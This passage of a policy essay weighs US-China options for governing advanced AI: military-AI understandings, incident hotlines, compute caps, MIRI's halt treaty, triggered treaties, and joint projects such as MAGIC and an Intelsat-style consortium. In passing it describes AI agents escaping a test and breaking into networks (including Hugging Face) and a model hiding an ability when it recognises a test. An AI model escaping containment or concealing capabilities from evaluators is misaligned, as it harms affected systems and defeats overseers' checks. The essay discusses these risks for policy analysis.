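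Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In a single interview, he referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then said only that a human must be involved before a major operation is launched. The last version would let AI choose targets by itself once an operation had begun. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

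It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but the only AI result he described afterwards was the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

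| Commitment | What it asks of both sides | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use them | Any way to check |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | An exchange of views | Its agenda, and whether it met in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A direct line for warnings | Which incidents count, who answers, and what happens next |
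| Military AI, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, a human involved in major military actions | What counts as "major" or "involved", and any way to check |

None of these commitments slows either country's AI development. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its controls on rented computing, and Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead.

### Warnings and shared research

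The easiest next step would be to set rules for what governments must report through the incident channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a wider group of countries agreed to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that America and China lack criteria for which AI incidents to report and could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

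If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one side could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A prompt message from Washington would help, but a real attacker could send the same message. After the May summit, Trump said that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American ones, so neither side has much reason to assume an accident. The message would be more believable if it included information that let the victim stop the intrusion, such as the addresses the agents were using.

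A government can also warn only of incidents it knows about, so each country would need its developers to report them quickly. The other side would then have to answer, and in a commentary on military hotlines, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese army would pick up the phone in a crisis. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. This may help if the army takes part.

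Shared safety research would go a little further. Bessent expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest technical exchange on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda and send technical experts along with senior officials.

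That is a sensible way to keep the talks from becoming another trade negotiation. It would also give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses, a benefit that former American officials stress in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). But each country needs officials who can judge the results and act on them. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

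Research on stopping misuse may be safer to share than research that makes stronger AI easier to control. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, progress on safety can lead a cautious state to deploy AI it would otherwise not have deployed.

### Bans on particular uses

A ban on a particular use of AI does not restrict general development. The nuclear and military understandings are bans of this kind, and the two countries could add a promise not to use AI agents against hospitals or nuclear command systems. Such bans are easiest to keep when breaking them brings little advantage. Automating the decision to use nuclear weapons would save minutes but create an enormous risk, so each side gives up little by keeping the Lima promise.

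Requiring human control puts an army at a greater disadvantage with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones, because a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't. Inspectors would struggle to verify such a rule, since an army can change its software after they leave. A rule that only requires someone to be "involved" would also allow a tired officer to approve a hundred targets an hour. More precise wording could state what the officer must see before approving an attack and which decisions software may never make.

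None of these bans would prevent a loss of control during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test, which a ban on military uses would not have covered.

### Limits on the pace of development

Governments could instead limit how fast AI improves. The simplest way is to cap the compute used in any one training run and raise the cap by an agreed amount each year. This would slow progress less than it appears to, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

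Suppose that without an agreement the compute in the largest runs would grow 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3). If a treaty caps the compute in these runs but lets the cap double each year, effective compute still grows sixfold a year, and progress that would have taken ten months takes about thirteen. To halve the pace, the cap could rise by only about 5% a year. These estimates assume that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic research, so a cap that also limited experiments would slow progress more.

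Countries negotiating a pacing agreement must also decide whose growth to limit. If American training runs were already at the cap and China's largest were a third of that size, China could triple its runs before the cap affected it, which Washington would see as helping a rival catch up. Limiting each country to the same percentage growth would preserve the relative gap, and Beijing would object that this was an attempt to hold it down. A limit on tested abilities would avoid counting chips, but developers can game a poor measure, a problem Kaplan found in OpenAI's proposal.

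### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

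The draft sets two thresholds for training:

- It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models.
- A developer must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring.

The upper threshold is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. This low limit leaves a wide safety margin in case some sites stay hidden or algorithms improve.

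Countries would also have to register their chips and move them into monitored facilities, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 18 days to reach 10²². One unregistered cluster therefore poses little threat at first. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could match the original 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 67 days.

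The MIRI researchers therefore want to restrict research as well as training. Members would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training a large model across thousands of scattered computers would do both. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the draft to enforce. They are also the most intrusive, because governments would be policing ideas.

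An international technical body would run inspections and monitor the chips, using a combination of proposed verification methods. If a country broke the rules, other members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. They could do the same to non-members that pursued superintelligence, and would deny non-members advanced chips until they joined. The draft therefore keeps the threat behind MAIM, but ties it to a written limit and adds inspections. Attacking a nuclear-armed state that had refused to join would still risk war.

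The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. The models that people could keep using during a halt are much stronger now than when the researchers wrote, so a halt begun today would need tighter rules on using AI agents for research than one begun in 2025.

### Treaties with a trigger

Countries that sign a conditional treaty agree now on what they would do later. In a 2025 paper, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed that countries set a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

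An agreement that takes effect only if AI threatens to escape control is useful when two governments disagree about the danger. A government that doubts this will ever happen expects to give up little by signing, and a more worried government gets a commitment it could not otherwise obtain.

The trigger is the difficult part of a conditional treaty. If it is vague, the leading country can deny that it has been met just when that country has most to gain from continuing. If it depends on tests, a model that recognises a test may hide the ability that should activate the treaty. A delay after the trigger would also be dangerous. If the software tasks that AI can complete double in length every four months, they grow eightfold during a year spent setting up inspections. The treaty would work only if countries built the chip register and monitoring equipment beforehand, so it would reduce the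 political difficulty much more than the preparation.

### What middle powers could do

Countries without frontier developers can act without waiting for the United States and China. Alex Amadori and colleagues have proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence, restrict dangerous AI work in their own countries and put growing economic pressure on countries that refuse to join. The coalition would have real power if it included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because neither superpower can make advanced chips without them.

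But these countries depend on the United States for security or trade, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, so they would be slow to threaten the American chip supply. Cutting off only China would strengthen American export controls. Treaties led by smaller countries have had mixed results. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and the United States largely stopped using them even though it did not join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

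Middle powers may do more good by supplying what the rivals need for an agreement. They could host inspectors, test monitoring equipment that neither side trusts the other to build, and report on chip production in their own factories.

### What would make a state sign and keep its word

The United States and China would both suffer if AI escaped control, but they also see AI as a source of power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects that competing interest to make "aggressive action together" very difficult, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The better an agreement detects cheating, the less the two countries need to fear uncontrolled AI for it to work.

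Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, a disaster at −9 and continued restraint by both sides at 0. If a secret project has a chance d of ending in disaster, completing it is worth (1 − d) − 9d, or 1 − 10d. Let p be the chance that the other side catches the project in time, and L the loss it can then impose. The government does better by complying if

(1 − p)(1 − 10d) < p × L.

A government that puts the risk at 20% would lose by cheating even if nobody could catch it, but one that puts the risk at 1% would cheat unless something stopped it. If the second government has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 0.9 to deter it, nearly as much as winning is worth to it. If the chance is 90%, a penalty of 0.1 is enough. Good verification can therefore make up for much of the difference between a worried government and an unworried one, while penalties without it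 would have to be very large.

The penalties also have to work against a superpower that can veto UN sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no single country could block them. An AI agreement could do something similar with benefits that expire. For example, the United States could license rented computing to China for three months at a time, renewing only after a clean inspection. It could then punish a violation without a vote. China would need equivalent leverage over the United States, perhaps through its rare earth exports.

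The same limit on training could burden America and China differently. America would leave far more computing power unused, but China would give up its chance of catching up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind is harder to persuade, and China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for signing. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against negotiating over those controls. That suits a technical exchange, but talks on a treaty to limit development would probably have to include them.

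### Whether China would cheat

American opponents of a treaty argue that China would sign, carry on in secret and overtake a country that kept its word. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it, and China's rulers face no opposition parties or free press that might expose a violation.

The risk that China would secretly cheat is a good reason to reject an agreement based on trust, but a weaker reason to reject a verified one, because China is already free to do everything the agreement would forbid. A treaty would leave the United States worse off only if American developers fell behind while a hidden Chinese project got ahead. Washington could guard against that by keeping American research teams employed on permitted work, so that they could quickly resume the work the treaty had stopped, and by insisting on inspections before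 it gave up anything it could not recover.

### Whether the United States would leave

Chinese officials have as much reason to doubt American promises. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the last after accusing Russia of breaking it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

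A long notice period for withdrawal would help protect China if the United States decided to leave an agreement, particularly if inspections continued until the period ended. Congress could also write the limits into American law, so that a president would need its consent to drop them. Neither measure would bind a determined government. China's better protection is that an American withdrawal would leave China roughly where it started, behind but free to compete. But China would be further behind if the United States had kept adding chips during the agreement while China's supply stayed restricted. China therefore has good reason to demand limits on building data centres as well as on training.

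### Whether a freeze would lock in the current order

A halt would leave American companies with the best models and the most chips. Countries have resented earlier agreements that preserved other countries' advantages. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. India has always refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only the five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and has built nuclear weapons of its own.

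But a freeze could also help the country in second place. If recursive self-improvement would let the leader pull further ahead, stopping early would keep China only a few months behind. China could keep using existing models in its factories and offices, which seems to be what its government mainly wants. Poorer countries would gain less from a freeze unless they could use existing models too, so a treaty would need to offer them access to win their support.

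An agreement with an end date would be easier for China to accept than a permanent one. The parties could renew it every two or three years, after reviewing the state of safety research and the balance of computing power. But each renewal would also give both sides a chance to leave, and the side that had gained most since the last one would be the most likely to leave.

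## Joint projects to build advanced AI

Rivals could also build advanced AI together. If the United States and China jointly owned a project and both received whatever it produced, neither would need to fear that the other would win. In the race models, this would lower enmity, because each side would benefit if the other won.

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, asked before a debate on a "CERN for AI" whether the phrase meant a central facility, a distributed network or a shared fund. For a race between hostile states, it matters more who belongs and what they build:

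- **A coalition of democracies** would pool its members' chips, money and researchers, and leave China out, at least at first.
- **A project with both powers in it** would build AI for the United States and China alike.
- **A shared safety laboratory** would study how to control AI while each country went on building its own.

Only a joint project that includes both rival powers could remove each one's fear that the other will win the race to advanced AI. A coalition of allies removes this fear only among its members. A joint safety laboratory doesn't remove it, but might make the race less dangerous.

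In October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he saw three possible endgames for AI, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He preferred an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, would merge the leading labs or channel their work through one consortium. In the third, which he called terrible, one company gets so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote, according to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*.

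### One developer for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most far-reaching joint project, a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. MIRI's draft treaty later set the same limit, which would now stop frontier training at every leading company.

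MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest at the time, and try to redesign them so that researchers could prove them safe. It would then make them more capable in small steps, stopping whenever it lacked such a proof. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, argues that the cap on outside projects would let researchers work this way without being drawn into a race.

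The United States and China could lead the consortium together, perhaps from a neutral site such as Singapore, with membership open to every country. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote on when a model was safe enough to release or whose researchers could see it. They also don't address whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

MAGIC depends more on its ban on outside projects than on its laboratory. If the two powers could enforce the ban, the race would end before the laboratory opened. The laboratory would then reward countries for stopping and give them a safer way to continue development. If they couldn't enforce it, MAGIC would join the race as a slow competitor.

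### CERN and its imitators

*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a public institution for trustworthy AI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would begin with the EU and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, which per year is roughly what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend each week in 2026. The institution could do valuable safety research and make Europe less dependent on others, but it couldn't stop anyone else from racing to build advanced AI.

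The original CERN shows that recent enemies can share a laboratory. Twelve European countries founded it nine years after the Second World War. Each member has one vote on its council and pays roughly according to its national income, and CERN publishes its results. Its physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there. But CERN's physics research has little military use, so no member had much reason to hide its work or build a secret rival.

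ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a harder test of cooperation between rivals, because the United States, China and Russia are all members of the project and fusion power could be very valuable. The three countries have kept working together through wars and sanctions, but the reactor is many years late. Outside developers would quickly overtake an AI project that moved so slowly.

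CERN is therefore a better precedent for a shared safety laboratory. Neither the United States nor China would hand over the weights of its best secret model, but researchers may not need them. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only months behind the best closed models. American and Chinese scientists could study it together and publish what they learned about controlling such systems, without revealing either country's unpublished methods.

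### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, treats it as proof that countries can share a technology with commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to work with partners, partly to win influence in developing countries at the Soviet Union's expense and partly to keep the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly.

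The United States started with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, but the most important decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5%. In practice, the members made most of these decisions unanimously. Members invested in the system, earned a return and had free access to its technical information. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

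The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. Unlike a second satellite network, a second project to build superintelligence could endanger everyone.

MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

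| | MAGIC | European CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | EU and close partners, with tiers for later members | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may join |
| Voting | No rule proposed | Member countries have final control through a board | By share of equity, with the US at 52% |
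| Model weights | In one closed facility, or a few | Inside the institution, with protection against theft | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder |
| Benefits | Shared "equitably" among members | Public research, applications and licences | Profits by investment, plus 10% of equity for all countries in good standing |
| Outside projects | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Free to continue | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, only with approval and oversight |

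Half of the Intelsat-style project's data centres would be in the United States, so MacAskill adds two protections against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch, and decrypting the model's weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. He includes the second protection only if it is technically feasible. It would be difficult to implement because a model has to be decrypted to run, and many of the machines running it would be in the United States.

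MacAskill expects most of the details to be wrong. He thinks the United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, and that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if it refused. He admits that such threats are a remote prospect in today's politics. They become more plausible if leaders expect AI to start improving itself very fast, but he thinks American leaders probably won't expect this.

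### What happened when America offered to share the bomb

The closest precedent for a leader offering to share a decisive technology is the plan that Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and would inspect all countries. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating.

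Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. The Soviet Union did not want to give up its veto in a body where America's friends had a majority. It also didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory while the United States still had bombs. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out.

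Baruch's plan asked the weaker side to give up its bomb programme at the start, in return for something the stronger side would deliver later. Perhaps no offer would have worked, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

### How a coalition would look from Beijing

Intelsat for AGI would make a similar demand of China. To join, or to count as a country in good standing, China would have to stop unapproved frontier training. If every country qualified, China's part of the reserved 10% would be about 0.9% of the equity, because half of that 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Even if China also bought the entire 23% for sale to later members, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. The founders' combined 67% would be just enough to win any vote,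 even if every other country opposed them.

MacAskill has tried to make the offer more attractive. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that Washington would reject its membership, but he invites China to join and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to some models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

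The draft also provides for new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's partners gained influence through a similar provision, but the United States needed their cooperation over ground stations, and after AGI it might not need anyone's cooperation.

The much larger training runs are meant to put the project so far ahead that it can pause without being overtaken. MacAskill would accept reaching AGI earlier in exchange for that control. Chinese leaders would see most of the world's chip supply chain backing an American-controlled effort to reach superintelligence first. That could give them a stronger reason than they have now to race, steal the weights or sabotage the project.

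A more credible offer would give China something of value on the first day, such as one of the keys needed to decrypt the weights. Congress would probably object. But China's government seems less determined to build superintelligence than Stalin was to build an atomic bomb, so a fair offer would have a better chance than the Baruch Plan had.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Companies could also combine their efforts without waiting for governments. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI said it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions.

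The promise still exists on paper. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its new for-profit company adopt the charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from critics of the restructuring, welcomed this but added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

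OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noted that they no longer mention stepping aside. Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. The old charter stayed on the company's website.

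To act on the promise in its charter, OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. Altman told staff in October that the company must not fall behind, so it is unlikely to decide soon that a rival qualifies. It would be even less likely to apply the promise to a Chinese project, so the charter could at best ease competition among American companies. A more modest form of cooperation is further along, as 龙 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body to support evaluators inside each company, though they disagree about whether the body should run tests itself.

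### One project and one target

If all frontier projects merged into one, no competitor would be left to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that one benefit of commercial competition is preventing a concentration of power. Forethought also considers concentrated power one of the main drawbacks of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies.

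MacAskill replies that a coalition is safer than an American government project, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. The members would certainly have that motive, but it is less clear whether they could act on it, since the United States could win every ordinary vote alone.

A single project would also give thieves a single target. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's computers off the internet, split its researchers into separate groups and vet them strictly. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that this can work, saying the US military kept it secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed so much information to the Soviet Union that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

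One heavily guarded project might still be safer than several companies with weaker security. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter adds that countries inside a shared project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves. But a country left outside would still have that reason, and every additional member brings more people who could leak secrets.

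### Sharing the benefits without building together

Countries could share what advanced AI produces even if they developed it separately. If countries expected cheap access to models, new medicines and some of the profits even after losing the race, they would have less reason to take risks to win. In the basic race model, with a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%.

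Scientific results are the easiest benefit to share, because passing on the design of a drug costs almost nothing. But governments fear domination by a rival more than they fear missing out on medicines or income. MacAskill's proposed commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty would therefore reassure them most, but it is also the hardest promise to believe. A state with overwhelming power could break it, and could also seize any shares that foreigners owned in the winning project.

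Sharing benefits before anyone has won the race is more convincing than promising to share them afterward. The United States could give Chinese hospitals and universities access to its medical and scientific models now, and Chinese developers could keep publishing their models' weights. Sharing finished products like these would do little to reduce the leader's advantage. Sharing chips or frontier models would reassure a rival more, but it would also help that rival catch up.
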